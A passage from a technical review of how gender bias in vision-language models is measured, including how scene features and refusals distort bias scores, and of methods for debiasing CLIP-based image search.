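| The average colour of the image | 58.0 |

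A photograph's average red, green and blue values were enough to predict gender better than guessing. Meister and colleagues suggest this is because many of the men stand on grassy sports fields, while many of the women appear in close-up. Women filled 18% of the picture on average, and men 13%. Some clues also carried over between collections, as a classifier trained on COCO pictures with each person covered by a box scored 60.7% on Open Images.

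These results show that the clues exist, but not that vision-language models use them. To test whether they do, researchers have to alter the clues and see whether the bias scores change.

### Changing the scene around the person

Hirota and colleagues did this in *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks*, using COCO, FACET, MIAP and PHASE. They first trained classifiers on equal numbers of men and women, giving each classifier a single feature. The colour classifier received the image shrunk to 8 × 8 pixels, and the background classifier received the image with the person blacked out.

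| Benchmark | Colour (%) | Lighting (%) | Objects (%) | Background (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 56.3 | 51.0 | 76.3 | 60.9 |
| FACET | 57.0 | 49.9 | 70.6 | 62.1 |
| MIAP | 57.5 | 51.7 | 73.3 | 58.3 |
| PHASE | 68.0 | 60.1 | 81.3 | 66.3 |

A list of objects predicted gender better than the background did, even though the background still contains most of the scene. The list may include things that people wear or hold, such as ties and handbags, which are removed from the background along with the person. If so, part of the "object" signal comes from the person's appearance.

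The researchers then altered each feature at three strengths and tested the models again.

| Feature | Change | Weak | Middle | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | Random shift in hue (scale of 0 to 255) | Up to 10 | 10 to 20 | 10 to 30 |
| Lighting | Random shift in brightness (same scale) | Up to 10 | 10 to 20 | 10 to 30 |
| Objects | Share of objects blacked out | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Background | Radius of the blur | 10 | 25 | 40 |

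They tested six generative models with YGap, the difference in "yes" answers between images of men and of women, and five contrastive encoders with MaxSkew@1000. For each alteration, they calculated the relative change in the score:

Δ = 100 × |(original score − new score) / original score|.

If a YGap of 2.0 points falls to 1.5, Δ is 25%.

Small alterations to the images could change the scores substantially. On average across the four benchmarks, blacking out 10% of the objects changed LLaVA-OneVision's score by 20% and the smallest CLIP model's by 17%. Weak blurring of the background changed mPLUG-Owl3's score on COCO by 175% and the smallest CLIP model's score on PHASE by 43%. Changes in lighting moved the scores by less than 10% in all but one case.

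The models' bias ranking also changed. When the researchers blacked out objects in FACET images, Qwen2-VL went from least biased to second most biased. Hirota and colleagues conclude that current tests often measure how models respond to spurious features rather than to gender.

### The causal argument

Their explanation starts with two routes that can link gender to a model's output. A benchmark is meant to measure the direct route, from the person's gender to the output. The indirect route runs through the scene. If women appear more often in kitchens, and kitchens make a model answer "yes" to a question about caring for others, the model will say "yes" more often for women even if gender has no direct effect on its answer. Smith and colleagues tried to close this route with edited pairs that kept the background fixed.

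By this reasoning, if men and women appeared in the same range of settings, altering the settings would leave the gap between them roughly unchanged. If their settings differ, the alteration affects the two groups differently and the gap changes. A large Δ would therefore mean that the original score depended partly on the settings.

This reasoning assumes that an alteration preserves the overall mix of settings. Shuffling backgrounds between photographs would preserve it, but blurring every background does not. Suppose men and women appear against identical backgrounds, and a model answers "yes" for 40% of the men and 30% of the women. If blurring halves the rate of "yes" answers for both groups, the gap falls from 10 points to 5. Δ is then 50%, even though the backgrounds were unrelated to gender.

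The researchers checked that gender stayed visible in strongly altered images, and people chose the original gender label at least 99.5% of the time. This does not show that a model could still tell what the person was doing, or that it treated a picture full of black patches as a normal photograph. The patches also occasionally covered part of a face.

The comparison between features has a related weakness. Lighting may have mattered little because the change was mild. Even the strong lighting change moved brightness by at most 30 of 255 units, or about 12%, whereas a blur can remove most of the detail in a background.

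Δ rose only modestly with how well a feature predicted gender. The correlation was 0.31 for generative models and 0.54 for encoders, or about 10% and 29% of the variation. Lighting in PHASE predicted gender slightly better than background in MIAP (60.1% versus 58.3%). Yet altering the lighting changed the generative models' scores on PHASE by less than 6%, while weak blurring changed their scores on MIAP by 6 to 88%. The type of alteration seems to matter at least as much as how well the feature predicts gender.

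### Large percentages from small scores

The largest percentage changes also come from small starting scores. The 175% change for mPLUG-Owl3 was from −0.92 to −2.53 points, which means the model answered "yes" about 1 percentage point more often for women before the blur and 2.5 points more often after it. Hirota and colleagues left out original scores below 0.5 points in absolute value, which removed 5 of the 24 combinations of model and benchmark, but a score just above that limit can still produce a very large Δ.

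The change in ranking looks less dramatic in the original units. The table gives YGap on FACET, in percentage points, for the five ranked models.

| Model | Original images | 20% of objects blacked out |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision | −1.70 | −1.52 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | −1.62 | −1.04 |
| mPLUG-Owl3 | −0.72 | −0.42 |
| EAGLE | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| Qwen2-VL | 0.65 | 1.20 |

Before the change, three models' scores were within 0.07 points of each other in absolute value, so Qwen2-VL's first place meant little. But its score nearly doubled afterward, which is a real change in the model's answers. The paper lists a Δ of 2.5% for this case, but its scores imply about 85%.

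This problem affects MaxSkew less because its starting values were higher, between 0.13 and 0.24, and chance adds little when K is 1,000. In the 43% case, the average MaxSkew rose from 0.180 to 0.250. In a single search, that rise would take the more common gender from 60% to 64% of the results. The two averages imply a rise of 38%, so the published 43% is probably an average of changes that the researchers calculated separately.

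Δ also doesn't show whether a score rose or fell. For the encoders, weakly blurring the background raised MaxSkew in all 20 combinations of encoder and benchmark, and blacking out 10% of the objects lowered it in all 20. The decrease fits the idea that objects contribute to the skew. The increase is harder to reconcile with the paper's conclusion, because hiding background detail should have reduced the imbalance if backgrounds had been producing it. Blurring the background may make the encoder rely more on the person, including the person's gender. It may also make the image resemble a professional portrait, which the encoder may associate with certain jobs.

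The experiment is good evidence that a bias score from ordinary photographs depends on much more than gender, so developers should not choose between models based on small differences in their scores. The scores may still reflect some gender bias.

### Reporting sensitivity beside the score

Hirota and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a benchmark without spurious features. Many features have no labels, so nobody can balance them, and image generators add new biases. Cropping each picture to the person, as the original YGap study did, removes most of the background, but it also removes context that a model would normally have. Hirota and colleagues recommend reporting each bias score with the model's average Δ.

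They also suggest a combined score,

β = bias × (1 + αΔ),

where α sets how much instability counts. In their example, a model with a YGap of 0.05 and a Δ of 10% is "more reliably unbiased" than one with a YGap of 0.03 and a Δ of 50%. The formula supports this only if α is greater than 2. With α = 1, the first model scores 0.05 × 1.1 = 0.055 and the second 0.03 × 1.5 = 0.045, so the unstable model still comes out ahead. A 50% change would take its YGap to 0.045 at most, which is the bottom of the first model's range.

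Bias multiplied by Δ is the size of the change in the original units. A clearer report would give the score before and after each alteration, with its sign. Readers could then see whether a model's score rose from 0.03 to 0.045 or fell to 0.015, since Δ is the same in both cases. This would also work for models whose scores start near zero, where Δ is unstable.

The basic proposal is still useful because such alterations take little effort, need no new photographs, and quickly show when a score depends on the scene. They would be more informative with a control, such as an equally strong alteration to a feature unrelated to gender in the dataset.

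### Weak skills that look like bias

Scores can also mislead for reasons other than spurious features. In VisoGender's pictures of a man and a woman together, a model must work out which of them is the doctor, for example, before it can choose a pronoun. In the workshop paper *Improving Bias Metrics in Vision-Language Models by Addressing Inherent Model Disabilities* (2024), Darur, Gouravarapu and colleagues argue that poor spatial reasoning distorts the gap between the scores for men and women on these pictures.

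The first check tested which part of each picture CLIP matched with a single word. With "man" or "woman", it picked out the right person 94% of the time. With the name of the occupation, it found the professional in 77% of pictures when the professional was a man and 63% when the professional was a woman. CLIP could therefore often identify a person by gender or occupation alone, but with the full caption it chose the right pronoun only 38% of the time.

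The researchers then helped the models by either adding the professional's position to the caption ("the doctor on the left") or drawing a red circle around the professional. The table gives accuracy on men minus accuracy on women, in percentage points, with average accuracy in brackets.

| Model | No help | Position in caption | Red circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | −37 (38%) | −20 (48%) | −33 (58%) |
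| OpenCLIP, 400 million pairs | −18 (31%) | −29 (46%) | −24 (41%) |
| OpenCLIP, 2 billion pairs | −26 (41%) | +32 (47%) | −30 (49%) |
| BLIP-2 | −28 (61%) | +28 (56%) | not tested |
| PaliGemma | +1 (44%) | −26 (36%) | not tested |

Darur and colleagues conclude that earlier tests overestimated CLIP's bias and underestimated OpenCLIP's. But for the larger OpenCLIP model, they report the gap with the position hint as −0.32, while the accuracies beside it (63% for men and 31% for women) give +0.32. If those accuracies are correct, the hint reversed the direction of the gap.

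The results do not show which gap is the true one. The position hint lowered the accuracy of BLIP-2 and PaliGemma, so it cannot have made up for a lack of spatial reasoning in them. Most of the other accuracies remained below 50%, where a gap may reflect little more than a preference for one pronoun. BLIP-2's gap on these pictures was also −28 points here without any help, compared with +9 in Hall and colleagues' original test. The experiment does show that a gap on a task the model cannot do is a poor measure of its bias, since a few extra words can reverse the gap.

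### Models that decline to answer

Newer models pose the opposite problem because they often refuse to guess. Hirota, Boone and colleagues (2026), in *Guardrail-Agnostic Societal Bias Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models*, sampled 300 prompts from each of four bias benchmarks, including PAIRS and the YGap questions. Five models refused between 35% and 100% of the prompts, depending on the benchmark. On the YGap questions, GPT-5 refused 97% and the open model InternVL3.5-38B refused 71%.

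The researchers counted "unsure" as a refusal, although it is the ideal answer when a model is asked whether a stranger is arrogant. High refusal rates are therefore partly desirable, but they leave few answers for calculating a gender gap. A model that declines to judge a photograph may also still treat its users differently by gender.

To test for this, the researchers attached a photo of a face from FairFace, presented it as the user's own, and asked for something unrelated to it, such as a short story about an imaginary person. They then compared the characters' jobs, education and personalities across users. No model refused the requests. With two genders, the score for a job is the difference between male and female users' shares of the stories that mention it. If 60 of 100 stories about engineers came from male users, the score would be 20 out of 100.

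All 20 models showed differences. For example, the stories that GPT-4o wrote for men featured more software developers. The average gender score in the story task was 14.5 for GPT-5 and 48.0 for InternVL3.5-14B. Even an unbiased model would be expected to average above zero, because a job that appears in only one story automatically scores 100. A model that invents many unusual jobs will therefore look more biased than one that repeats a few.

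Close-up faces and unrelated tasks reduce the influence of the scene, but they do not produce one general measure of bias. A model's score in the story task barely predicted whether it gave men more technical explanations or answered exam questions more accurately for them. The correlations between tasks ranged from −0.11 to 0.21. Xiang and colleagues found similar disagreement between tasks in captioning and pronoun tests.

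### Multiple-choice answers and free text

Khazaie, Radwan and Raza (2026), in *FairLens*, compared multiple-choice and free-text answers from the same eight models. They showed the models 1,505 faces and asked 69 questions about hiring, law enforcement and healthcare, of which 38 were multiple-choice and 31 asked for free text.

An answer is "sound" if it follows the facts stated in the question, or if it is "Cannot tell" when a face is not enough to determine the answer. Another AI model judged whether the free-text answers contained bias based on appearance. The table also shows how often each model assigned a role or status when it should have chosen "Cannot tell".

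| Model | Sound answers (%) | Unsupported role or status (%) | Biased free text (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ovis2.5 | 93.8 | 5.4 | 12.2 |
| InternVL3 | 88.1 | 7.8 | 10.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 85.7 | 13.1 | 7.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 77.1 | 6.9 | 1.8 |
| Qwen3-VL | 65.8 | 31.9 | 11.2 |
| CogVLM | 62.3 | 30.6 | 21.9 |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 35.0 | 82.2 | 19.5 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision | 21.9 | 99.0 | 14.6 |

Ovis2.5 gave sound answers most often but wrote biased text nearly seven times as often as GPT-5.2. The correlation between soundness and biased text, calculated from the table, is about −0.53. Models with better multiple-choice answers tended to show less bias in free text, but with eight models this could easily be chance.

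Some of the mismatch may come from the questions. The free-text set includes requests to explain why someone might mistakenly see the person as threatening. A model that answers by describing other people's prejudice could appear biased itself. The biased-text rate also covers race and age, so it does not measure gender bias alone. In the multiple-choice questions, "Cannot tell" always comes last, which would help a model that favours the final option.

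FairLens also shows that a small gap between groups can be falsely reassuring. Llama-3.2-Vision wrongly answered 99% of the time by assigning an unsupported role or status, but its rates for different groups were within 0.7 points of each other.

A gap of a few percentage points can also be a large ratio. In the hiring questions, Qwen3-VL gave an unfavourable answer for 1.4% of men and 0.3% of women. The gap was only 1.1 points, but the rate for men was 4.8 times the rate for women. Llama-3.2-Vision's gap in healthcare was much larger, at 11.8 points, but the ratio was only 1.3. Khazaie and colleagues recommend reporting both figures, though they give no confidence intervals for either.

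### What the labels leave out

All these scores depend on the labels that sort people into men and women. In a balanced set, if 5% of the labels in each group are wrong at random, a true gap of 10 points appears as 9, so random errors make a model look slightly less biased than it is.

Errors that follow stereotypes do more damage. An annotator who sees short hair and a suit may label a woman as a man. The women left in the pictures labelled "woman" then look more conventionally feminine than women in general, so a test that uses those labels partly compares masculine with feminine clothing. Meister and colleagues make a similar point about their classifier, which could predict the gender labels from an outline or a colour. They suggest that it may be predicting something like the gender of the person most likely to be holding an umbrella. For PHASE, the background was cropped out before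 annotation, which removes clues from the scene but leaves the clothes.

Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues (2024) provide a rare check of perceived gender against people's own identity in *Online images amplify gender bias*. They had 6,392 workers label faces in Google Images results for 3,495 social categories, such as "nurse" and "neighbour". Three workers judged each face, and all three agreed on 91% of the images. They found that women were under-represented in images compared with text, and the result held in a second collection, which covered 72,214 celebrities labelled by self-identified gender. Perceived gender can thus be good enough for a broad count of men and women, even if it is wrong for some individuals.

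Even this study excluded the roughly 2% of workers' judgements that were "non-binary". A third label would still be a worker's guess, so measuring how models treat non-binary people would require photographs of people who have stated their gender and agreed to take part.

Two-gender scores also average over race and age. *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (2025), a study of nearly 1.4 million online images and videos, found that women appeared younger than men across occupations, although the US census shows no systematic age difference in the workforce. A search that returned five men in their fifties and five women in their twenties would have a perfect MaxSkew. Age can also confound a gender test, since a model that links youth with junior jobs would assign those jobs to women more often when the women pictured are younger. The 2026 study by Hirota, Boone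 and colleagues avoided this by matching the ages and races of its male and female users. Matching isolates the effect of gender, but it does not show whether a model treats Black women differently from both Black men and white women.

### From scores to harm

A bias score matters most if it predicts what happens to people who use a model. The closest evidence comes from experiments with image search. *Representativeness and face-ism* cites a 2015 study by Kay, which found that search results shifted people's estimates of an occupation's gender split by about 7%. Guilbeault and colleagues had 423 Americans look up occupations on Google, and those who searched for images held stronger gender associations afterwards than those who searched for text.

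In *Propagation of societal gender inequality by internet search algorithms*, Vlasceanu and Amodio (2022) tested whether such beliefs affect decisions. They showed 130 Americans image results for four unfamiliar jobs, such as peruker (a wig maker). Some results showed 90% men and others 50%. Participants then chose between a male and a female applicant. Those who had seen the balanced results for a job were about 25 percentage points more likely to choose the woman. A change in whom they pictured doing the job accounted for about two-thirds of this effect.

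Participants made a hypothetical choice right after seeing the images, and they had few existing beliefs about the jobs. The imbalance was also much larger than the averages in most benchmarks. A search with 90% men has a MaxSkew of 0.59, while the encoders that Hirota and colleagues tested averaged 0.13 to 0.24 on the original images, equivalent to 57 to 64% of one gender in a single search. Individual queries can be more skewed, but these experiments do not show what a 60-40 imbalance does, or whether people who use a model with a lower score make fairer decisions.

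Evidence on individual mistakes is more mixed. In *Measuring machine learning harms from stereotypes*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024) showed 600 people a page of photo-search results with errors. Some people saw results in which the program had wrongly found an oven in pictures of women, which fits a stereotype. Others saw results in which it had wrongly found an oven in pictures of men or a bowl in pictures of women. The groups' beliefs, attitudes and behaviour did not differ significantly afterwards. A single viewing may be too little to change a stereotype that people already know.

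Some people still found the errors harmful. In a separate study of 100 participants, women rated stereotypical errors 1.06 points more harmful than neutral ones on a scale from 0 to 9. Men's ratings did not differ significantly. The survey platform offered only "male" and "female" as genders, so non-binary people were again missing from the results.

Wang and colleagues also asked 80 Americans which of COCO's 80 objects are stereotypically linked with a gender. Only 13 objects, including handbags, ties and trucks, got a yes from more than half of the people asked about them. Nobody chose keyboards, although earlier research had treated a link between keyboards and men as a stereotype. A score that averages over all objects, as bias amplification can, gives a link between men and keyboards the same weight as one between women and ovens.

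Weighting errors by how harmful people find them could lead developers to protect stereotypes. In a further study of 300 people, men rated errors involving clothing and cosmetics as more harmful when the errors broke a stereotype, such as lipstick wrongly detected on a man. Wang and colleagues suggest this may reflect anxiety about masculinity or hostility towards transgender people.

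## Mitigation trials in retrieval models

Few organisations can afford to retrain an encoder the size of CLIP on balanced data, so most mitigation research takes a trained contrastive encoder and changes the queries or embeddings, or adds a small component. The trials mainly use four versions of CLIP: ResNet-50, which is an older design, and three newer ones, ViT-B/32, ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/14, in increasing order of accuracy.

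### Balanced sampling and deleted dimensions

FairSample is an early exception that acts during training. Wang and colleagues applied it to SCAN, the search model they trained themselves. For each caption c, SCAN compares the matching image v with a mismatched image ṽ, using the loss

[γ − S(v, c) + S(ṽ, c)]₊,

where S is similarity, γ is a fixed margin and the brackets turn negative values into 0. Training therefore pushes the right image above the wrong one by at least γ. When a caption names no gender, FairSample takes the wrong image from pictures of men half the time and from pictures of women half the time.

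Using this rule alone lowered search accuracy too much, so the researchers gave it a weight of 0.4 and the ordinary loss 0.6. On Flickr30K, Bias@10 (the average surplus of men in the top ten) fell from 0.40 to 0.35, but the share of queries that ranked the correct image first also fell, from 41.4% to 35.8%. On COCO, bias fell by about 0.02 and first-place accuracy rose slightly. The reason the method helps is not obvious. Where men outnumber women, it uses images of women as wrong images more often than random sampling would, which on its own should push women down the ranking.

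Their other method, CLIP-clip, needs no training. For each of the roughly 500 numbers in an image embedding, the researchers estimated its mutual information with the gender label, which is zero if the number does not help predict gender. They deleted the 100 most informative numbers from the image and text embeddings and ranked the images using the rest.

| Images searched | Bias@10 before | Bias@10 after | Correct image in top ten before (%) | Correct image in top ten after (%) |
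|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, 1,000 at a time | 0.26 | 0.21 | 88.0 | 86.0 |
| COCO, 5,000 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 64.7 | 62.0 |
| Flickr30K, 1,000 | 0.36 | 0.30 | 93.6 | 91.3 |

Deleting 100 numbers reduced bias by 18 to 24% and accuracy by two or three points. When 400 were deleted, the correct image appeared in the top ten for only 34% of queries on COCO. Deleting 100 random numbers for comparison would show how much of the fall in bias comes from removing gender information and how much from weakening the search.

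### Prompt tokens trained against a classifier

Berg, Hall and colleagues (2022), in *A Prompt Array Keeps the Bias Away*, left the encoder unchanged and put two extra tokens in front of each query. Each token is a list of trainable numbers that does not correspond to a word. A classifier predicts the gender of the person in an image from the image's similarity scores with queries such as "a photo of a smart person". Training adjusts the tokens to make the classifier fail, while also updating the classifier to improve its predictions.

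The tokens could achieve this by giving every image the same score, which would make the search useless. Berg and colleagues therefore added CLIP's usual matching loss, computed on image-caption pairs from Flickr30K. They tested ViT-B/16 on FairFace using MaxSkew@1000, which compares the more common gender's share of the top 1,000 results with its target share.

| Version of CLIP | MaxSkew@1000 on FairFace | Correct image in top five on Flickr30K (%) |
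|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.233 | 85.9 |
| Fewest dimensions deleted | 0.122 | 82.6 |
| Most dimensions deleted | 0.056 | 63.7 |
| Tokens trained only against the classifier | 0.073 | 64.2 |
| Tokens trained only on matching | 0.247 | 90.6 |
| Tokens trained on both | 0.113 | 88.5 |

In a single search with a 50/50 gender target, a fall from 0.233 to 0.113 would mean that the more common gender's share of the results fell from 63% to 56%. The combined version's apparent improvement in search comes from training on Flickr30K captions and then testing on Flickr30K. The bias training lowered accuracy by about two points compared with tokens trained only on matching.

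The correction transferred poorly between datasets. When Berg and colleagues trained tokens against the classifier on UTKFace, a smaller face collection, MaxSkew on FairFace fell by only 8%, and NDKL, which covers the whole ranking, rose by 4%. When they trained on FairFace instead, MaxSkew on UTKFace fell by 37%, but from only 0.034, and NDKL rose by 17%.

### Projecting out a gender direction

Chuang, Jampani and colleagues (2023), in *Debiasing Vision-Language Models via Biased Prompts*, used no labelled images. They took the embeddings of prompts such as "a photo of a male" and "a photo of a female" as the columns of a matrix A, and multiplied the text embeddings by

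P₀ = I − A(AᵀA)⁻¹Aᵀ,

where I is the identity matrix. This removes everything that the prompts span. For a single direction d of length 1, it is the subtraction that Marin-Llobet and colleagues applied to visual tokens, z − (z · d) d.

A two-dimensional example shows what this does. Suppose "a photo of a man" has the embedding (0.6, 0.8) and "a photo of a woman" has (−0.6, 0.8). The difference between them, scaled to length 1, gives the gender direction d = (1, 0). The query "a photo of a doctor" is z = (0.28, 0.96), which leans slightly towards men. Removing the gender direction gives

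(0.28, 0.96) − 0.28 × (1, 0) = (0, 0.96),

or (0, 1) after scaling back to length 1.

| Image | Embedding | Similarity before | Similarity after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man in a white coat | (0.60, 0.80) | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| Woman in a white coat | (−0.60, 0.80) | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Man in a white coat with a stethoscope | (0.28, 0.96) | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Bus | (0.60, −0.80) | −0.60 | −0.80 |

The first two pictures now tie, and the bus stays last. The man with the stethoscope still comes first because his picture fits "doctor" better on the remaining coordinate. If stethoscopes appeared mostly in pictures of men, the results would still favour men, even though the query no longer has a gender component.

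The result also depends on finding the right direction. If the prompts had given (0.96, 0.28), which is about 16 degrees off, the corrected query would have been (−0.28, 0.96). This would have reversed the bias, with the woman scoring 0.94 and the man 0.60.

To reduce such errors, Chuang and colleagues added a calibration step. It uses pairs of prompts that should mean the same once gender is gone, such as "a photo of a male doctor" and "a photo of a female doctor". With zᵢ and zⱼ as the embeddings of a pair, S as the set of pairs and λ as the strength of the calibration, the matrix becomes

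P* = P₀ [I + (λ/|S|) Σ (zᵢ − zⱼ)(zᵢ − zⱼ)ᵀ]⁻¹.

The added term shrinks embeddings along the directions in which the paired prompts differ most.

They tested both versions on classifying hair colour in celebrity photographs and measured the gap between average accuracy and accuracy on the worst combination of hair colour and gender. With ViT-L/14, plain projection increased the gap from 14.9 to 15.9 points, while calibrated projection reduced it to 10.1. With ResNet-50, the paper reports that plain projection increased the gap from 6.4 to 25.0 points. That last result may be a copying error, because its average accuracy, worst-group accuracy and gap are all identical to those for ViT-L/14 on a test with birds.

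### Learned corrections

A network can also learn what to remove. Seth, Hemani and Agarwal (2023), in *DeAR*, first trained a classifier to read race, age and gender from CLIP's image embeddings of FairFace photographs. They then trained a single linear layer R, which turns each image embedding e into

new e = e + R(e).

Training keeps the new embedding close to the old one while making the fixed classifier unsure and wrong. It never changes CLIP itself.

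Seth and colleagues base the method on the idea that a simple linear function can isolate gender. As evidence, they report that a regression predicted the difference between the texts "photo of a woman" and "photo of a man" from the difference between pictures of a woman and a man, with an error below one in a million. But the text difference is the same for every pair of pictures, so a regression with a constant term could predict it perfectly without using the pictures.

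*A Unified Debiasing Approach for Vision-Language Models across Modalities and Tasks* (2024) criticises DeAR because its results depend on several settings, such as the weights given to competing training goals.

SANER, a 2025 method by Hirota and colleagues, corrects text embeddings instead. It trains a network to remove gender information from the embeddings of descriptions that name no gender, while preserving it in descriptions such as "a female doctor". It needs no images with gender labels, but it doesn't change the gender information in image embeddings. The comparisons below don't include it.

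### Replacing coordinates or removing a subspace

*A Unified Debiasing Approach for Vision-Language Models across Modalities and Tasks* proposes SFID, a milder variant of deleting dimensions. SFID finds the embedding dimensions that best predict gender and replaces their values with the averages over images for which a classifier predicts gender with low confidence.

*Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate* tested whether gender information is confined to a few of an embedding's numbers. On FairFace embeddings from ViT-B/32, a simple classifier recognised gender with 94.7% accuracy before SFID replaced 100 of the 512 numbers and 94.0% afterwards. Of the 100 numbers most useful for recognising gender, 37 were also among the top 100 for race. Only 40 were also among the top 100 for gender on FACET, compared with about 20 expected by chance.

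The paper's own method, SPD, removes whole directions. It trains a linear classifier to predict gender, removes the direction the classifier relied on, and repeats this on what is left. Finally, it adds the same average value back along the removed directions for every image. Gender recognition was 92.9% after removing one direction, 67.7% after five and 59.3% after ten. This shows that gender information is spread over several directions, and removing only one may achieve little.

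The researchers then searched Flickr30K with gender-neutral captions. Their version of MaxSkew takes absolute values and uses each gender's share of the collection as its target.

| Method | CLIP ResNet-50 | CLIP ViT-B/32 | XVLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.188 | 0.172 | 0.236 |
| DeAR | 0.182 | 0.139 | 0.207 |
| Deleted dimensions | 0.154 | 0.092 | 0.221 |
| Learned prompt tokens | 0.203 | 0.150 | 0.236 |
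| SFID | 0.141 | 0.074 | 0.203 |
| SPD, five directions | 0.118 | 0.070 | 0.186 |

SPD has the lowest score for every model, but the order of the methods is uncertain. Each score is an average of ten runs. For ViT-B/32, SPD's score is only 0.004 lower than SFID's, while the standard deviations range from 0.06 to 0.11. The comparison also puts the prompt tokens at a disadvantage, because Berg and colleagues trained them for ViT-B/16, which is not in the table.

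With ViT-B/32, a classifier could still predict gender almost perfectly from the embeddings after SFID, while SPD removed much of the gender information. The two methods nevertheless produced nearly the same skew. Classifier accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how many men and women a search will return. That depends on whether the gender information in the image embeddings affects their similarity to the query.

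### Correcting images and text together

Image search compares two embeddings, so correcting one leaves gender information in the other. Joint V-L, a 2025 method by Zhang and colleagues, trains a network to correct both after aligning the bias in images with the bias in text.

Lian, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Closed-Form Solution for Debiasing Vision-Language Models with Utility Guarantees*, correct both sides with a formula that needs no training or labelled images. They have a language model write several male and several female versions of the query. The male versions of a query about doctors, for example, include "a photo of a male doctor" and "a photo of a masculine doctor". They then average the embeddings in each set and use the difference between the two averages as the gender direction.

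They point out that projecting out the gendered prompts themselves also removes meaning the prompts share, such as "doctor". In the two-dimensional example, the prompts for a man and a woman span the whole plane, so removing both would leave nothing of the query. Removing only the difference between the two prompts avoids this.

The method also stops short of full removal. Let g be the part of an embedding that lies along the gender direction and n the rest, each scaled to length 1. The corrected embedding is

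u = αg + √(1 − α²) n.

Setting α to 0 removes the gender component completely. The formula instead sets α so that the fraction of the gender component that remains equals the embedding's distortion divided by the distortion that full removal would cause.

For the doctor query (0.28, 0.96), the formula gives α = 0.108, which keeps 39% of the gender component. The difference in similarity between the man and the woman in white coats falls from 0.34 to 0.13. Correcting both pictures as well reduces the difference to 0.05. For other values, the formula always leaves about 38% to 50% of an embedding's gender component.

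The table compares several methods within the study, using ViT-L/14 on Flickr30K. The target for MaxSkew is again each gender's share of the collection.

| Method | MaxSkew@1000 | Correct image in top five (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 0.203 | 91.0 |
| Projection | 0.141 | 84.4 |
| Calibrated projection | 0.143 | 85.3 |
| SFID | 0.136 | 86.8 |
| Learned prompt tokens | 0.129 | 87.2 |
| Deleted dimensions | 0.117 | 87.7 |
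| Lian and colleagues | 0.118 | 90.4 |

The new method reduces skew about as much as deleting dimensions does but loses 0.6 points of search accuracy instead of 3.3. Correcting only the text or only the images left MaxSkew at 0.133 or 0.134, which supports correcting both. Calibration, which had helped with hair colour, made no clear difference here.

The "utility guarantee" in the title limits how much the similarity between an image and a text can change, but the paper acknowledges that it does not guarantee search accuracy. In the two-dimensional example, the similarity between the query and the first man's picture can change by up to 0.57. The man's and the woman's pictures originally differed by only 0.34 in their similarity to the query, so the guarantee would allow changes large enough to reorder the results.

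### Correcting only some searches

All these methods apply a fixed rule. *Selective Test-Time Debiasing for CLIP via Reward Gating* decides separately for each query, on the grounds that a search for a bridge needs no gender correction:

1. The method finds the image most similar to the query. It compares that similarity with the average similarity between the image and a set of prompts for men and women. If the first exceeds the second by less than 0.02, it treats the query as sensitive to gender.
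2. For a sensitive query, it takes the 1,024 highest-ranked images and estimates each person's gender from the average embeddings of men and women in a labelled source dataset.
3. It adjusts CLIP's text encoder in ten small steps. Images that fit the query earn a reward, and images of the over-represented gender receive a penalty.
4. It ranks the images again and restores the original encoder before the next query.

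Other queries get three steps without the penalty. The table shows the results for gender with ViT-B/32. The methods that need gender labels were trained on UTKFace, so their results on FairFace and FACET show how well they transfer.

| Method | MaxSkew on UTKFace (source) | MaxSkew on FairFace | MaxSkew on FACET | ImageNet accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 0.066 | 0.138 | 0.485 | 63.4 |
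| Deleted dimensions | 0.098 | 0.253 | 0.500 | 62.2 |
| Prompt projection | 0.089 | 0.094 | 0.417 | 60.4 |
| Joint correction | 0.043 | 0.108 | 0.469 | 62.5 |
| Selective correction | 0.054 | 0.088 | 0.050 | 69.8 |

When the target is an equal gender split, a score of 0.485 corresponds to 81% of one gender in the results of a single search, and 0.050 corresponds to 53%. On FACET, which shows people in full scenes, the older methods barely changed the original score. Joint correction had the lowest score on its source data but reduced the FACET score by only 0.016. Success on one set of faces is therefore weak evidence that a method will work on photographs of people at work.

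The selective method's result on FACET is striking, but the comparison favours it. It balances the top 1,024 images for each query, and MaxSkew is then computed on the top 1,000. The other methods apply their corrections without using the list of images on which they are scored. A fairer comparison would be with a simple program that re-ranks the same 1,024 images by estimated gender.

Most of the gain in ImageNet accuracy comes from using ViT-L/14, a larger and more accurate CLIP model, to compute the reward for matching the query. When the researchers used ViT-B/32 for the reward instead, accuracy was 64.2%, less than a percentage point above the original. The reduction in skew on UTKFace hardly changed.

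The ImageNet accuracy figure is also almost no help in judging the corrected searches, because the gender penalty was active for only 0.1% of ImageNet queries, compared with 99.8% of FACET queries. When the researchers applied the penalty to every query in one experiment, ImageNet accuracy fell from 70.4% to 54.0%. The balanced FACET results might therefore be less relevant than the original ones, but the researchers do not report how many of the balanced results show the occupation in the query.

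It does check queries that name a gender, such as "a photo of a male doctor". With ViT-B/16, the share of the top ten results showing the requested gender fell only slightly, from 69.2% to 67.2%. Without the reward for matching the query, it fell to 53.2%, close to an even split.

The method is also slow, and its results depend on the source data. A search with ViT-B/16 took 4.5 milliseconds with the original model, 111 with the method when the penalty was off and 467 when it was on. The ViT-B/32 score on FACET was 0.050 when the gender averages came from UTKFace and 0.137 when they came from FairFace. For age, the method barely lowered MaxSkew on FACET, from 0.752 to 0.741.

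### What the search tests leave out

Seth and colleagues point out that cropped face photos give no reason why a description should or should not apply to someone. A close-up doesn't show whether a person is honest or works as a doctor, so for such queries a random order is as good as any other. From equal numbers of men and women, a random top 1,000 would have a MaxSkew of about 0.02, lower than every score in the table for the selective method. A low score on FairFace or UTKFace may therefore mean only that a method has weakened the link between query and image.

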